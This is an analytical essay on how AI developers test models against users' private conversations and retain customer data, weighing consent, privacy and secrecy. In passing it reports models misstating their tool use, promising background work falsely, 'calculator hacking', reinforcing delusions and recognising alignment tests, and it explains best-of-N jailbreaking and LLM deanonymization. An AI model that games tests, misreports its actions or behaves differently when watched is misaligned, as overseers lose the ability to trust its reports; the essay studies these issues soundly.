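There is less evidence that the replay can find unknown faults. The only example is calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, a common fault that was found retrospectively. Rare faults are harder to discover than to count, and the limit of about one in 200,000 messages applies only to failures that OpenAI already tracks. When the team searched the 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misalignment, it could rule out only those that occur at least once in about 35,000 answers, and even that assumes the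 audit would detect anything that appears ten times.

The results on evaluation awareness are stronger. The traditional tests that GPT-5.2 almost always recognised covered alignment and question answering as well as coding. The difference between programming and chat therefore does not explain the gap between those tests and the replay. The team also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested for alignment, and found them in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from alignment tests and in 0.018% of real conversations. On every measure, the replay was within a factor of 2.6 of real use.

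### Employees' coding sessions

Agents are harder to test this way, because a coding session can include hundreds of actions on files and networks that have since changed. If an unreleased model repeated those actions on live systems, it could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead had another model simulate the tools' outputs. It gave that model the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, past examples of tool outputs and read-only access to network services.

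OpenAI used about 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions with GPT-5.4 to simulate their use of GPT-5.5. A third model was given pairs of real and simulated sessions and tried to identify the real one. It chose the simulated session 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitating model had none of the extra material, that figure was 11.6%.

Employees are an obvious group to ask before customers, since they know what the company makes and usually write code for it. But they depend on the company for their wages, so their agreement means less if refusing could count against them. They are also the easiest subjects to reach, which *The Belmont Report* treats as a reason for caution.

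### Did the users agree?

Replaying a customer's conversations does not override any norm if the customer understood the data setting and left it on. It is harder to judge when the customer never looked at the setting.

According to OpenAI's help page *Data controls in ChatGPT*, the data-sharing setting, labelled "Improve the model for everyone", is on by default for personal accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* adds that opting out covers only new conversations. But if someone who has opted out gives an answer a thumbs-up, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, and she may not realise that she has shared something she meant to withhold.

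A user who looks for an explanation will mostly read about training. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that shared content helps improve the models' abilities and safety, but does not mention replaying old conversations on unreleased models. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* lists product development and research among the company's purposes, and these are broad enough to cover a replay. OpenAI also announced the method in June 2026, but few users are likely to read a research announcement.

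OpenAI could reply that someone who accepts training, which is the greater intrusion, has little reason to object to a replay. That is a good argument about people who accepted training, but it doesn't cover people who never knew about the switch, because they accepted neither use. Replaying their conversations does infringe the norm of consent, though much less seriously than if they had refused.

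A user who changes her mind about sharing her conversations may not be able to withdraw them. OpenAI removes deleted conversations from its systems within 30 days, except those it has already de-identified and separated from the user's account for model improvement. Once a conversation has been separated from her account, the company cannot easily find it again.

### What volunteers' conversations can replace

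Since replaying conversations violates some users' consent, OpenAI should use a less intrusive method if one works as well. It has tested one possible alternative by replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat on its newer models. WildChat is a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its makers offered free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who expressly agreed to let them publish the de-identified transcripts.

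Across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, forecasts of failure rates were wrong by an average factor of 1.75 when based on recent private conversations and 2.44 when based on WildChat. If a failure occurs in 10 of every 100,000 answers, an average error would mean forecasting either 17.5 or 5.7 per 100,000 from the private conversations, and either 24.4 or 4.1 from WildChat.

Whether this difference matters depends on the decision. Suppose the old model fails 10 times in 100,000 answers, the forecast for the new one is 20, and the developer will delay the release if the rate has risen. Taking the average errors as a rough guide, a forecast of 20 from private conversations suggests a true rate between about 11 and 35, so the new model is probably worse. The same forecast from WildChat suggests between about 8 and 49, so the rate may not have risen. But if the developer would delay only for a tenfold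 increase, either source would usually be good enough.

Some of the error is probably due to chance. A failure with a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would appear about ten times in OpenAI's WildChat sample, but the count could often be 7 or 13 instead. A developer could reduce this part of the error by replaying more of the million conversations.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared at a similar rate in a replay of public WildChat conversations and in real use. This weakens the case for using private data, because calculator hacking is the one new fault that OpenAI credits its private replay with finding. But they already knew about the fault when they measured it, and did not show that an audit of WildChat would have discovered it.

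WildChat did much worse on failures that involve tools or long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors in six such categories, including false claims about tools and promises to work in the background, were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. That figure probably exaggerates the typical case. The research paper, which covers fewer models, gives an average error of only 2.5 across all the misalignment categories, and the same six make up most of those. The most likely explanation is that a few very large errors account for most of the higher figure. Results for the six categories were also significantly worse on a second measure, which allows for chance in rare events, so the weakness is real, though its size is uncertain.

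This is because people in 2023 were not asking chatbots to do tasks such as searching several websites and assembling a spreadsheet. About two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

OpenAI could establish all this only by using private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll had to compare WildChat's predictions with real failure rates, which they estimated from at least about 200,000 private conversations per model. A developer that stopped examining private conversations would not know when its public substitute had gone out of date. But checking a substitute is a smaller task than using private data for every test. One company could check a public collection occasionally and let other developers and outside researchers use it.

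### Could someone recognise the writer?

Both kinds of replay rely on removing identifying details, and recent research has weakened the case for trusting that protection.

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) studied the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan who were paid to donate them. Personal information appeared in 34.5% of the unfiltered messages. The researchers removed messages in which people stated facts such as their age or religion, then asked a language model to infer each user's country, gender and age group from the rest. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group, where 1 is perfect.

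Many of the guesses rested on stereotypes. The model mistook half of the women for men and did not correctly identify any user aged 45 or over. A wrong guess can also harm someone if a company acts on it. Still, learning that a user is a young man in Brazil is much less revealing than learning his name.

Two studies did try to identify people from their interviews. In December 2025, Anthropic published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, after removing some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, selected the 24 that mentioned published work and used a model with web search to match six of them to particular publications. Some of these publications were single-author theses, which identified the scientist interviewed. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried to identify the scientists in 33 of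 the interviews. They judged that their system had identified nine correctly and two wrongly, but they could not fully verify the matches.

Scientists who describe their own publications are unusually easy to identify, so these rates don't apply to ordinary chats. But some chats also contain a lot of personal detail, and trying to identify people has become cheaper, with Li spending less than 50 cents on each interview.

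Better filters help only up to a point. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) found that a commercial tool for removing personal details failed to protect 74% of the information in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. They also found that differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single person's data has much effect on the result, reduced the risk but made the text much less useful. This is a particular problem for safety tests, which may depend on one odd detail in a request.

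*The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026), a study of how requests develop during a conversation, concludes that removing identifying details from chat logs is not enough, so anyone who holds the logs must also control access to them and keep as little as possible. A replay inside the company has some advantages by that standard. Only people with access to the test set could try to work out who wrote a message, and OpenAI promises not to re-identify de-identified data except where the law requires it. OpenAI also samples separate messages, which reveal less than someone's whole history.

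WildChat has no such protection. Anyone can download it, and in ten years people will be able to search it with better models. *Trust No Bot* (2024), an analysis of what people reveal to chatbots, found deeply personal disclosures in WildChat, and the researchers alerted its maintainers to sensitive examples. WildChat's users agreed to publication, but probably few foresaw how easily software might trace them. When Li reported the matches to Anthropic, the company replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the script for one group of interviews had assured participants that nothing they shared would be personally attributed to them.

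Volunteers' conversations are therefore not necessarily the least intrusive choice. WildChat has better consent than OpenAI's private sample but worse privacy. A collection that people knowingly join and the developer keeps confidential would have both better consent and better privacy.

### Other ways to intrude less

**Aggregate analysis.** A developer can let software read the conversations and show its staff only general patterns. Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in 2024, uses a model to summarise conversations, groups similar summaries and presents the groups to analysts. The OpenAI project that Sheahan describes searched for conversations in which users' moods had worsened. It groups the faults it finds, much as Clio groups summaries, but its AI judges quote the conversation as evidence, so it protects users less than a system that reports only the groups.

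With aggregate analysis, fewer people read private messages, though software still processes them all. Its main weakness for testing a new model is that it describes the model people have already used. In OpenAI's comparison, the previous model's failure rates predicted the new model's about as well as the replay did across all 20 behaviours. But even a thorough analysis of GPT-5.2's conversations could not have shown that GPT-5.4 would misstate its use of tools three times as often.

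Conversations written by a model expose no user unless the model copied them from real ones. Sheahan and Carroll compared WildChat with Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented conversations. The two methods ranked the eleven models they had in common almost identically, with a correlation of 0.97. A developer may therefore not need real conversations if it only wants to know which of two models generally behaves better.

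The agreement between the two rankings doesn't show that invented conversations can predict how often a particular failure will occur. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may reflect general quality, such as how well a model follows instructions, more than the serious dangers that Petri targets. An OpenAI model also judged the WildChat answers, including those from OpenAI's models.

**Paid donations.** The donors in Zaman and Garimella's study exported their ChatGPT histories and received more than the local minimum hourly wage. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), which seems to use the same collection, reports that the full collection has 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people. OpenAI used about as many conversations for each of its three older models.

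The donated conversations provide less information than the same number of independent ones, because one person's conversations resemble each other. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of conversations per person and *ρ* measures how alike they are. Here *m* is about 162. If *ρ* were 0.05, the donated conversations would be equivalent to about 22,000 independent ones. If a developer instead bought 20 conversations from each of 10,000 people, the total would be almost the same but equivalent to about 100,000 independent conversations. The donors, who come from four countries and sign up for paid online tasks, also differ from ChatGPT's users as a whole.

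For rare and serious failures, a small set of conversations donated by people who were harmed can be better than a huge random sample. In real use, GPT-5.4 reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs about five times in 100,000 answers, so even a large random sample would contain few examples to study. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) obtained transcripts from 18 people who had experienced delusions and other psychological harm while using chatbots. With approval from a university review board, they replayed 589 excerpts on newer models, using much the same method as OpenAI.

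Their results also suggest that developers can miss a danger if they test only on short conversations. When the researchers placed 350 earlier messages before the excerpt, failures to discourage self-harm by users with suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. WildChat would be poorly suited to detecting this effect because its conversations are brief.

Moore and colleagues chose excerpts that contained harmful answers, so their study cannot show how common such answers are. To protect privacy, eight members of the team checked the excerpts by hand after software had removed identifying details. They did not release the longer histories because they considered it infeasible to check those too. OpenAI's 1.3 million conversations are far too many to check by hand.

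### Is the extra accuracy worth it?

The best argument for using private conversations is that developers can learn from them about changes that the alternatives are likely to miss, particularly when the model uses tools. The harm to each user is fairly small, because the company already holds the conversations, software does most of the reading, and the user's own service stays the same. OpenAI also grades real conversations after release, so software would still examine what users write if the company gave up the replay.

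That last point is weaker than it looks, because one use of people's data does not justify another. The benefit is also less certain than the headline figures suggest, because a forecast protects users only if the company acts on it. OpenAI says it has used the replay to inform safeguards and release decisions, but it gives no example in its announcement of a decision that the replay changed.

The comparison with WildChat also overstates what OpenAI would lose by relying on consent. WildChat's conversations are older than those in OpenAI's private sample, involve different models and lack tools, and its users gave permission in a different way. The gap between 1.75 and 2.44 reflects all these differences combined. OpenAI could ask current ChatGPT users to join a testing panel and keep their conversations confidential. The panel's conversations would be up to date and include the same tools,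 so the main remaining difference would be that volunteers are not typical users. The company could measure that difference by comparing how often the model fails each group. OpenAI does not test this option in either publication, so it has not shown that it needs conversations from people who never made a choice.

Until a developer has tried such a panel, it has a reasonable case for replaying conversations from people who left sharing on, if it restricts access to them and uses only as many as the forecast requires. The case is strongest for predicting failures that public and invented conversations predict badly. It is weak for ranking models by general behaviour, because the alternatives already do that well.

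The developer should also tell users about the replay next to the setting that controls it. This cannot spoil a replay of conversations that have already ended. It might change who shares conversations in future, but the people who then opt out would be those who object. A separate setting for testing could also bring back some users who had opted out, because someone who does not want her words used to train a model may not mind the company replaying them once and deleting the copy.

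## May a developer keep data it promised not to keep?

Some business customers use AI models under zero data retention (ZDR), which means the developer doesn't store their conversations and so can't replay them in tests. In June 2026 Anthropic told these customers that they could use its most capable models only if they let it keep their prompts and the models' answers for 30 days. Anthropic wanted the data to catch misuse rather than to test safety, but the case matters for testing too because it was an unusually clear test of a developer's claim that it had to keep data. Anthropic called the rule essential in August, and by 1 September both Anthropic and OpenAI had announced ways to look for the same attacks without holding data that their staff could read.

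### What ZDR covers

According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, an organisation has to request zero data retention (ZDR), and many features are excluded. For example, if a customer has Claude run code, Anthropic may keep the data involved for up to 30 days.

Other exceptions apply whether or not the customer chooses them. Anthropic may keep a conversation for up to two years if its automated systems flag it, even under ZDR. US law requires AI companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company keeps images flagged as possible abuse, including those from ZDR customers, so that people can check them. If a clinic sends a photograph of a child's rash and the software flags it by mistake, a reviewer may look at it.

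Few customers would say OpenAI breaks its promise by keeping those images. It discloses the exception, the law requires the reports, and the exception covers only flagged images. Anthropic's new rule was much broader because it applied to every prompt, suspicious or not.

### The June rule

The rule took effect on 9 June 2026 for what Anthropic calls Mythos-class models. These were Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners may use, and Claude Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model with extra safeguards, particularly in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* argues that some attacks become visible only across many requests.

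In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. If each variation has a 1 in 200 chance of success, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is 1 − 0.995^500, or about 92%. Software that checks each request separately may flag none of them, but anyone who saw all 500 together would recognise the attack.

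Anthropic also mentions government espionage and extortion campaigns using stolen data. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes a similar example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one.

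Anthropic allowed only a small group of its approved reviewers to read conversations, and only after a flag for potential serious harm or at the customer's written request. Their tools blocked copying and downloading, and a tamper-proof log recorded every access. Anthropic promised to delete the data after 30 days, except where a safety investigation or the law required it to keep some. It also said it would not train models on the data.

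By 26 July Anthropic had reworded these promises in Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.

| Subject | Wording in June | Wording by late July |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "Trust and safety purposes" | "Our safety work" |
| When staff may read a conversation | After a flag for potential serious harm, or at the customer's written request | Through a "controlled access path", with a flag for potential harm as one example |
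| Reviewers' tools | They prevent export, copying and downloading | No mention |
| What Anthropic keeps beyond 30 days | Data in a safety investigation, or data the law requires it to keep | Data its automated systems have flagged, or data the law requires it to keep |

Anthropic may have changed only the wording and not its practice, and its reviewers' tools may still block downloads. But customers can hold the company only to what it promises. "Safety work" could include replaying a customer's prompts on the next model, a use that fits less naturally under "trust and safety purposes". Anthropic has not said that it replays prompts this way.

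The change to the deletion rule could affect many harmless conversations. Suppose customers hold ten million conversations in a month, and 100 of them are part of attacks. Software flags 90 of those 100, along with one in every thousand harmless conversations, or about 10,000. More than 99% of the flagged conversations are then harmless. Under the June wording, Anthropic would delete flagged conversations on time unless it opened an investigation, but under the later wording it could keep them because of the flag alone.

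Anthropic's other pages left the question open. In late November, *Covered Models* again limited the exception to safety investigations and legal duties, while the technical documentation still allowed the company to keep any flagged data for up to two years.

### What customers objected to

CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the new models because storing proprietary data would violate privacy frameworks and the GDPR. This overstates the restrictions in European law, which does not forbid a supplier from storing data for 30 days on a customer's lawful instructions. But a firm may have promised its own clients more privacy than the law requires.

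Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* later described the practical difficulties. A firm that lets another supplier hold its data has to notify its customers and update contracts. Strict rules also govern who may see privileged legal material, drug-safety reports and non-public information. An Anthropic reviewer may lack the training and clearance that the firm's own staff have to read such documents.

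PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* cites a Reuters report of 10 June that Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers examined the new data retention requirement. TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* reports that the company worried about staff sharing confidential information with the model. Microsoft also sells access to Fable 5 through its Foundry platform, so it is unlikely to have objected to the model itself.

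In a risk report published in August and quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and pose "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not adopt it. It still believed that retaining data was essential for detecting sophisticated attacks spread over many requests.

### Searching data that the developer's staff cannot read

OpenAI took a different approach on 19 August, when it previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related requests while the customer keeps the data. Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September.

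Suppose a bank's programmers use Fable under EFS. The bank stores their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days in its own cloud account, encrypted with keys it controls. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the cloud provider runs Anthropic's software, which occasionally scans the data for 15 minutes. If the software finds signs of an attack, the bank receives an alert with details of the conversations. Anthropic also receives an alert but has no access to the data behind it. The bank's security staff then decide what to do.

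| | June rule | Private Safety Processing | EFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the data sits | With Anthropic, or in Amazon's or Google's cloud for customers who use Claude there | On the customer's infrastructure; OpenAI is also developing an option to store it itself | In the customer's own cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | The customer only if it is eligible to add its own | The customer | The customer |
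| What the developer learns from a flag | The contents of the flagged conversation | The category and severity of the activity | That there is an alert |
| Who reviews a flag | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer, though OpenAI decides whether to act against the account | The customer |

Both new systems protect customers from curious or careless employees at the developer and from anyone who steals the developer's files. But software still has to process the text, and customers must trust that software to send out no more than it should.

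Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), said that with the June rule Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the developer to hold the alert. EFS brings Anthropic close to OpenAI's position. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a regulated firm now has to staff the alert queue.

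Leaving the review to the customer works well when a thief has stolen a bank's password, because the bank wants to stop him as much as Anthropic does. It works badly when the customer is a criminal who has set up a company, since he will not report himself. The developer would then have to act on an alert without seeing the evidence. If the alert is wrong, an honest customer may have to disclose confidential material to get its account back. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* notes that OpenAI has explained little about how it handles false alarms, beyond saying that customers may choose to share information when they appeal.

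Attacks spread over several customers may also be harder to find. Anthropic says it needs to compare activity across accounts. If an attacker splits his requests equally among accounts stolen from three companies, and each company stores its own data, a scan of any one company's data covers only a third of them. The developer might solve this by combining alerts from the three scans, but only if each third is suspicious enough to trigger an alert.

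### What was in use by December 2026

OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing in September. In late November, only a small group of companies had access, and OpenAI had given no date for a wider launch, according to the Russian news report *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). Anthropic released an early version of EFS on 23 November. Anthropic's request form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, states that applying does not guarantee access.

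Anthropic still requires 30 days' data retention by default for all six Mythos-class models (versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Mythos and Fable). EFS keeps this requirement but lets the customer hold the data. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that Anthropic exempted the latest version of Opus, another of its model families.

While customers wait for EFS, Anthropic lets some of them use the Fable models with ZDR for internal business applications. Anthropic's usage rules still apply, its software still checks requests as they arrive, and it may withdraw the arrangement, for example after misuse.

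Outsiders have little evidence about how well either system works. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reported in August that the technical details were not public. OpenAI had promised a white paper for September, but there was still no public sign of it in early December. In June and July, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* linked to a white paper on the June rule's security design, but the October version did not.

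No one had published an independent evaluation of either system by then. OpenAI says in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, that the four organisations it is admitting to its laboratories will assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The assessment of monitoring could include Private Safety Processing, but it might not.

On 25 November OpenAI also began testing Private Inference, which should hide a customer's data even while the model answers. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, explains that it relies on confidential computing, in which isolated hardware processes data that the machine's operator cannot read. The hardware is meant to let outsiders verify its security. This would help customers confirm that OpenAI cannot read their prompts, but it would not show whether the monitoring software catches attackers.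 Gogia considers Private Safety Processing entirely feasible but also hard to verify.

### Was it necessary for Anthropic to hold the data?

Anthropic's argument in June supported a narrower rule than the one the company adopted. Recognising a pattern over several weeks requires some record of the earlier weeks, but the developer does not have to keep the full text, or keep it where its own staff can read it. On its policy page, Anthropic compared retention only with checking requests one at a time.

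To detect best-of-N jailbreaking, a developer might not need to keep any text. It could count each account's slightly suspicious requests and discard their contents. Houze's example is harder, because questions about remote access are ordinary on their own. Software could store short labels instead of full text, such as "asked about remote access", but its designers would need to know in advance which labels will matter. Full text lets investigators look for attack methods nobody anticipated and helps them clear innocent customers.

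The idea of searching data that the developer's staff cannot read was also familiar. Tetali, an OpenAI engineer, argued in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a conference talk on the programme by mid-July 2026, that encryption and confidential computing could support strong safety checks without routine staff access. He also described unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates, and called the subject an open area of exploration. Anthropic therefore had reason to believe in June that no finished system could search data this way.

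That belief would satisfy Childress and colleagues if it was held in good faith. But it supports only a temporary rule, and Anthropic set no end date. Several parts of EFS already existed. Some customers could add their own encryption keys in June, and retained data stayed in Amazon's or Google's cloud for customers who used Claude there. Anthropic still had to build the software that scans a customer's data store and reports what it finds. It announced EFS 12 weeks after the rule took effect and released an early version about 12 weeks after that.

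Anthropic says it worked with customers to design EFS after many of them had found retention difficult. If it had asked the same banks in the spring, while the rule was still a draft, it might have learned that they would accept monitoring as long as they held the data. It could then have announced the June rule as a stopgap.

EFS has since shown that Anthropic is willing to rely on data that its own staff cannot read. It does not show that the new method works equally well, and the necessity test compares only equally effective measures. Neither company has published a detection rate for its system. Anthropic has not shown how well the June rule worked either. In its September announcement, it cited "substantial evidence" of attempted misuse but did not say how many attacks it found only because it had kept ZDR customers' data.

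The temporary ZDR arrangement is stronger evidence against the rule. From September, Anthropic let selected customers use Fable without retention before EFS was ready, so it did not consider retention essential for them. It could argue that it knew these companies and could cancel the arrangement. But Anthropic grants ZDR to one organisation at a time, so it already knew something about each of these customers in June. It could have examined them then and exempted those with the lowest risk. Stolen passwords weaken this argument, since an attacker could use even a reputable bank's account, but that risk was just as great in September, when Anthropic granted the exemptions.

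The rule therefore did worse on least infringement than on necessity. The 30-day retention period is easier to defend. If an attacker sends one revealing request every ten days and the software needs three to recognise him, a 30-day store would be enough, but a seven-day store would never hold more than one. But an attacker who knows the limit can wait 20 days between requests, so a published limit works better against hasty attackers than patient ones. Anthropic did not explain why it chose 30 days.

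### A new offer or a broken promise?

All of this assumes that Anthropic overrode a norm, which it could deny. It kept its old terms for older models and applied new terms only to new ones, so a customer who did nothing kept everything Anthropic had promised. Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) had to turn on retention for a particular workspace before they could use Fable 5. Otherwise, their requests to the model returned an error. Anthropic also announced this rule, whereas it hid another of Fable 5's safeguards from users.

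That is a good answer for most customers. Someone who sells a book without conditions does not have to sell the sequel on the same terms. The FTC's doctrine on changed privacy promises also supports this answer, because Anthropic's rule covered only data the company had not yet received.

But Ross counted implicit promises too. Anthropic acknowledged in its risk report that customers had "come to expect zero retention". If its sales staff had encouraged a hospital to build its records system on Claude by suggesting that future models would offer zero data retention, the hospital would have a complaint even if its contract mentioned only existing models. If customers merely assumed that the terms would continue, Anthropic owed them clear notice and perhaps help in adjusting, but it did not have to keep offering the same terms indefinitely.

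The old offer also has to remain a real choice. If Anthropic withdrew its older models in a year, or stopped fixing their faults, ZDR customers would have to accept retention or leave. Moving to OpenAI would be fairly easy for a bank that uses Claude only to summarise documents, but much harder for one that has spent a year building software around it.

The people whose information is in the prompts may have no choice. A law firm that has promised its clients zero data retention can turn on retention for Fable with a few clicks. Anthropic has made the firm a new offer, but if the firm accepts without first asking its clients, it breaks its promise to them. Anthropic could reduce that risk by having the firm confirm, before it turns on retention, that its promises to clients allow it.

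### The customers who could not bargain

The redesigned systems, EFS and Private Safety Processing, are only for business customers. OpenAI's zero data retention (ZDR) controls have never applied to its Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. Anthropic described its own Free, Pro and Max plans as "unaffected" by the June rule, because it already retained those users' conversations. On its retention page in June, Anthropic promised only the organisations losing ZDR that it would restrict who could review their data and log access to it. Consumers may have similar protection under other policies.

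Some of this difference is reasonable. A bank has a cloud account for its data and security staff to review alerts about its employees. An individual usually has neither, and if he is planning an attack, sending the alert only to him protects nobody. Attackers can also open many consumer accounts more easily than they can pass a developer's checks on business customers. A developer therefore has good reason to let its own reviewers examine flagged consumer conversations.

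A developer has less reason to keep all the other conversations in a form its staff can read. According to the Russian report, Apple uses an approach similar to Private Inference to process requests to Siri, a consumer product, in the cloud. A developer could encrypt consumers' conversations, let only software scan them, and let a reviewer open one only after the software flags it. It could also tell the user afterwards, unless doing so would help an attacker. These measures would cost money and might slow investigations, but the same was true of EFS.

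Business customers had more influence than individual users because Anthropic needed their money. It discussed EFS with every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system and with a quarter of the hundred largest American companies. OpenAI was offering these customers an alternative, and both companies were preparing to go public. A woman who asks Claude about an abortion may have as much to lose from a leak as a bank does, but cancelling her subscription would barely affect Anthropic's revenue.

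Bargaining helped show that the claim of necessity was weak, because the banks had the expertise to propose something better and Anthropic had a reason to listen. But it protected only those who took part. When a developer finds a less intrusive method for its largest customers, it should have to explain why it cannot offer the rest something comparable, since whether such a method exists does not depend on how much the affected person spends.

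## How much may be hidden from users, and for how long?

The banks could bargain over Anthropic's retention rule because the company had announced it. People can't refuse or complain about a test they have never heard of. But some tests and safeguards stop working once people know the details, so a developer may have a good reason to withhold some of them.

### Silence and false impressions

Suppose a developer wants to know which of two warnings about paracetamol overdoses people are more likely to follow, and shows each to half its users for two weeks. It could tell users nothing about the test. It could publish a general notice that it sometimes compares safety messages, without saying which ones or when. It could explain the comparison afterwards, as researchers do when they debrief participants. Or it could mislead users, for instance by telling anyone who asks that everyone sees the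 same warning.

With the general notice, a user can decide beforehand whether to keep using the product. If she hears about the comparison afterwards, she can at least complain or ask which warning she saw. If she is never told, she can do none of these things, and if she is misled, she may also act on something untrue. For example, a pharmacist might print the warning in a leaflet because she believes it is the company's settled advice.

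A company can mislead people without stating anything false. infed's *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life* gives the example of a doctor who has seen worrying early test results. When his patient asks about the tests, he cheerfully says the results will be available tomorrow. That is true of the final results, but his manner deceives her. Similarly, if an app shows a notice whenever it switches to a weaker model, users will assume that nothing has changed when they see no notice. Making another kind of change without telling them is then deceptive, although it might not be in an app that never showed such notices.

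### Bok's test

In *Lying* (1978), the philosopher Sissela Bok argues that people who lie for a good cause judge their own lies too kindly. They see the good they hope to do, overlook the damage to trust, and seldom imagine being the one deceived. She therefore asks whether they could publicly justify the lie to reasonable people, including those they mean to deceive. Consulting a few colleagues isn't enough because they tend to share the liar's interests and assumptions. A company's staff have the same problem when they discuss a hidden test only among themselves.

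*Test to Determine Whether One Should Lie* adapts Bok's test for use by counsellors. They first ask whether a truthful alternative exists, and if one does, they should take it. By this standard, a developer that could run its test on volunteers should do so, even if the public might forgive it for deceiving users.

EBSCO's summary of the book distinguishes circumstances that might excuse a lie from reasons that could justify one before anyone tells it. A company that apologises after users discover a hidden test is asking them to excuse the test, but justifying it would require reasons the company could have given them beforehand.

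It could give those reasons without revealing every instance. Drivers can debate whether the police should use unmarked cars without learning which cars are unmarked. Bok concludes that a democratic government can justify only deceptive practices that citizens can openly debate and consent to in advance.

### Secret details and public policies

Immanuel Kant proposed an older version of the test, in which an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle behind it, is incompatible with publicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) points out that the result depends on how generally one states the principle. If the police announce the date of a raid on the mafia, they will find nobody there, but they can safely announce that they sometimes raid without warning.

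A developer can abuse this by stating its principle so generally that it rules out no test. "We test our services to improve safety" would cover both showing users a new warning label and deliberately giving them a bad answer. The principle has to be specific enough for users to know what might happen to them.

The encyclopedia also discusses the legal philosopher David Luban's suggestion that if a plan would fail once people knew of it, this counts against the plan only if the people who would frustrate it have, at least in part, good moral grounds for doing so. If thieves would use an announcement to avoid detection, the developer has done nothing wrong by keeping quiet. If ordinary users would turn off data sharing because they don't want strangers reading about their marriages, their resistance is a reason not to go ahead.

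Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, took nearly the opposite view. He thought secrecy might make an act right that would be wrong if done openly, and that this opinion should itself stay fairly secret. A company that followed him would run hidden tests and also conceal its policy of running them. Once users discovered one such test, they would have little reason to believe the company's assurances about anything.

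In "Democratic Secrecy" (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argues that citizens can't hold officials to account for what they can't see, yet some policies that citizens would approve of can't work in the open. *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007) quotes his description of this as a conflict that "arises within the idea of the democratic process itself". *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) develops the point by arguing that the principles behind the public's right to know also set its limits. Chatbot users face a similar conflict. A user who wants to know how the developer treats her also wants it to catch the thief who has stolen her password, and a full description of how it looks for thieves would help him avoid being caught.

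Thompson's arguments for secrecy appeal to necessity and to what *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* calls "second order publicity about first order secrecy". The first-order secret might be the list of phrases a filter looks for. Second-order publicity means that officials disclose and defend the decision to keep the list secret, so that citizens can debate it. By this reasoning, an AI developer may hide the details of a test if it has publicly defended the policy of hiding them.

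In *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Dorota Mokrosinska, a philosopher at Leiden University, explains why an appeal to necessity is not enough to justify secrecy. The British government used a veto meant for exceptional circumstances to withhold the minutes of Cabinet discussions about Iraq. The Information Commissioner observed that, by this reasoning, important minutes would always count as exceptional. Mokrosinska argues that any threshold for secrecy tends to fall like this, because each new threat seems to justify a lower one.

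She allows that a community may learn of a secret measure and have no reason to regret it. Following the philosopher David Owen, she calls such a measure vindicated, but it remains unjustified, and the officials had no authority to take it. By the same reasoning, a developer's hope that users will one day be glad it deceived them doesn't give it permission to deceive them.

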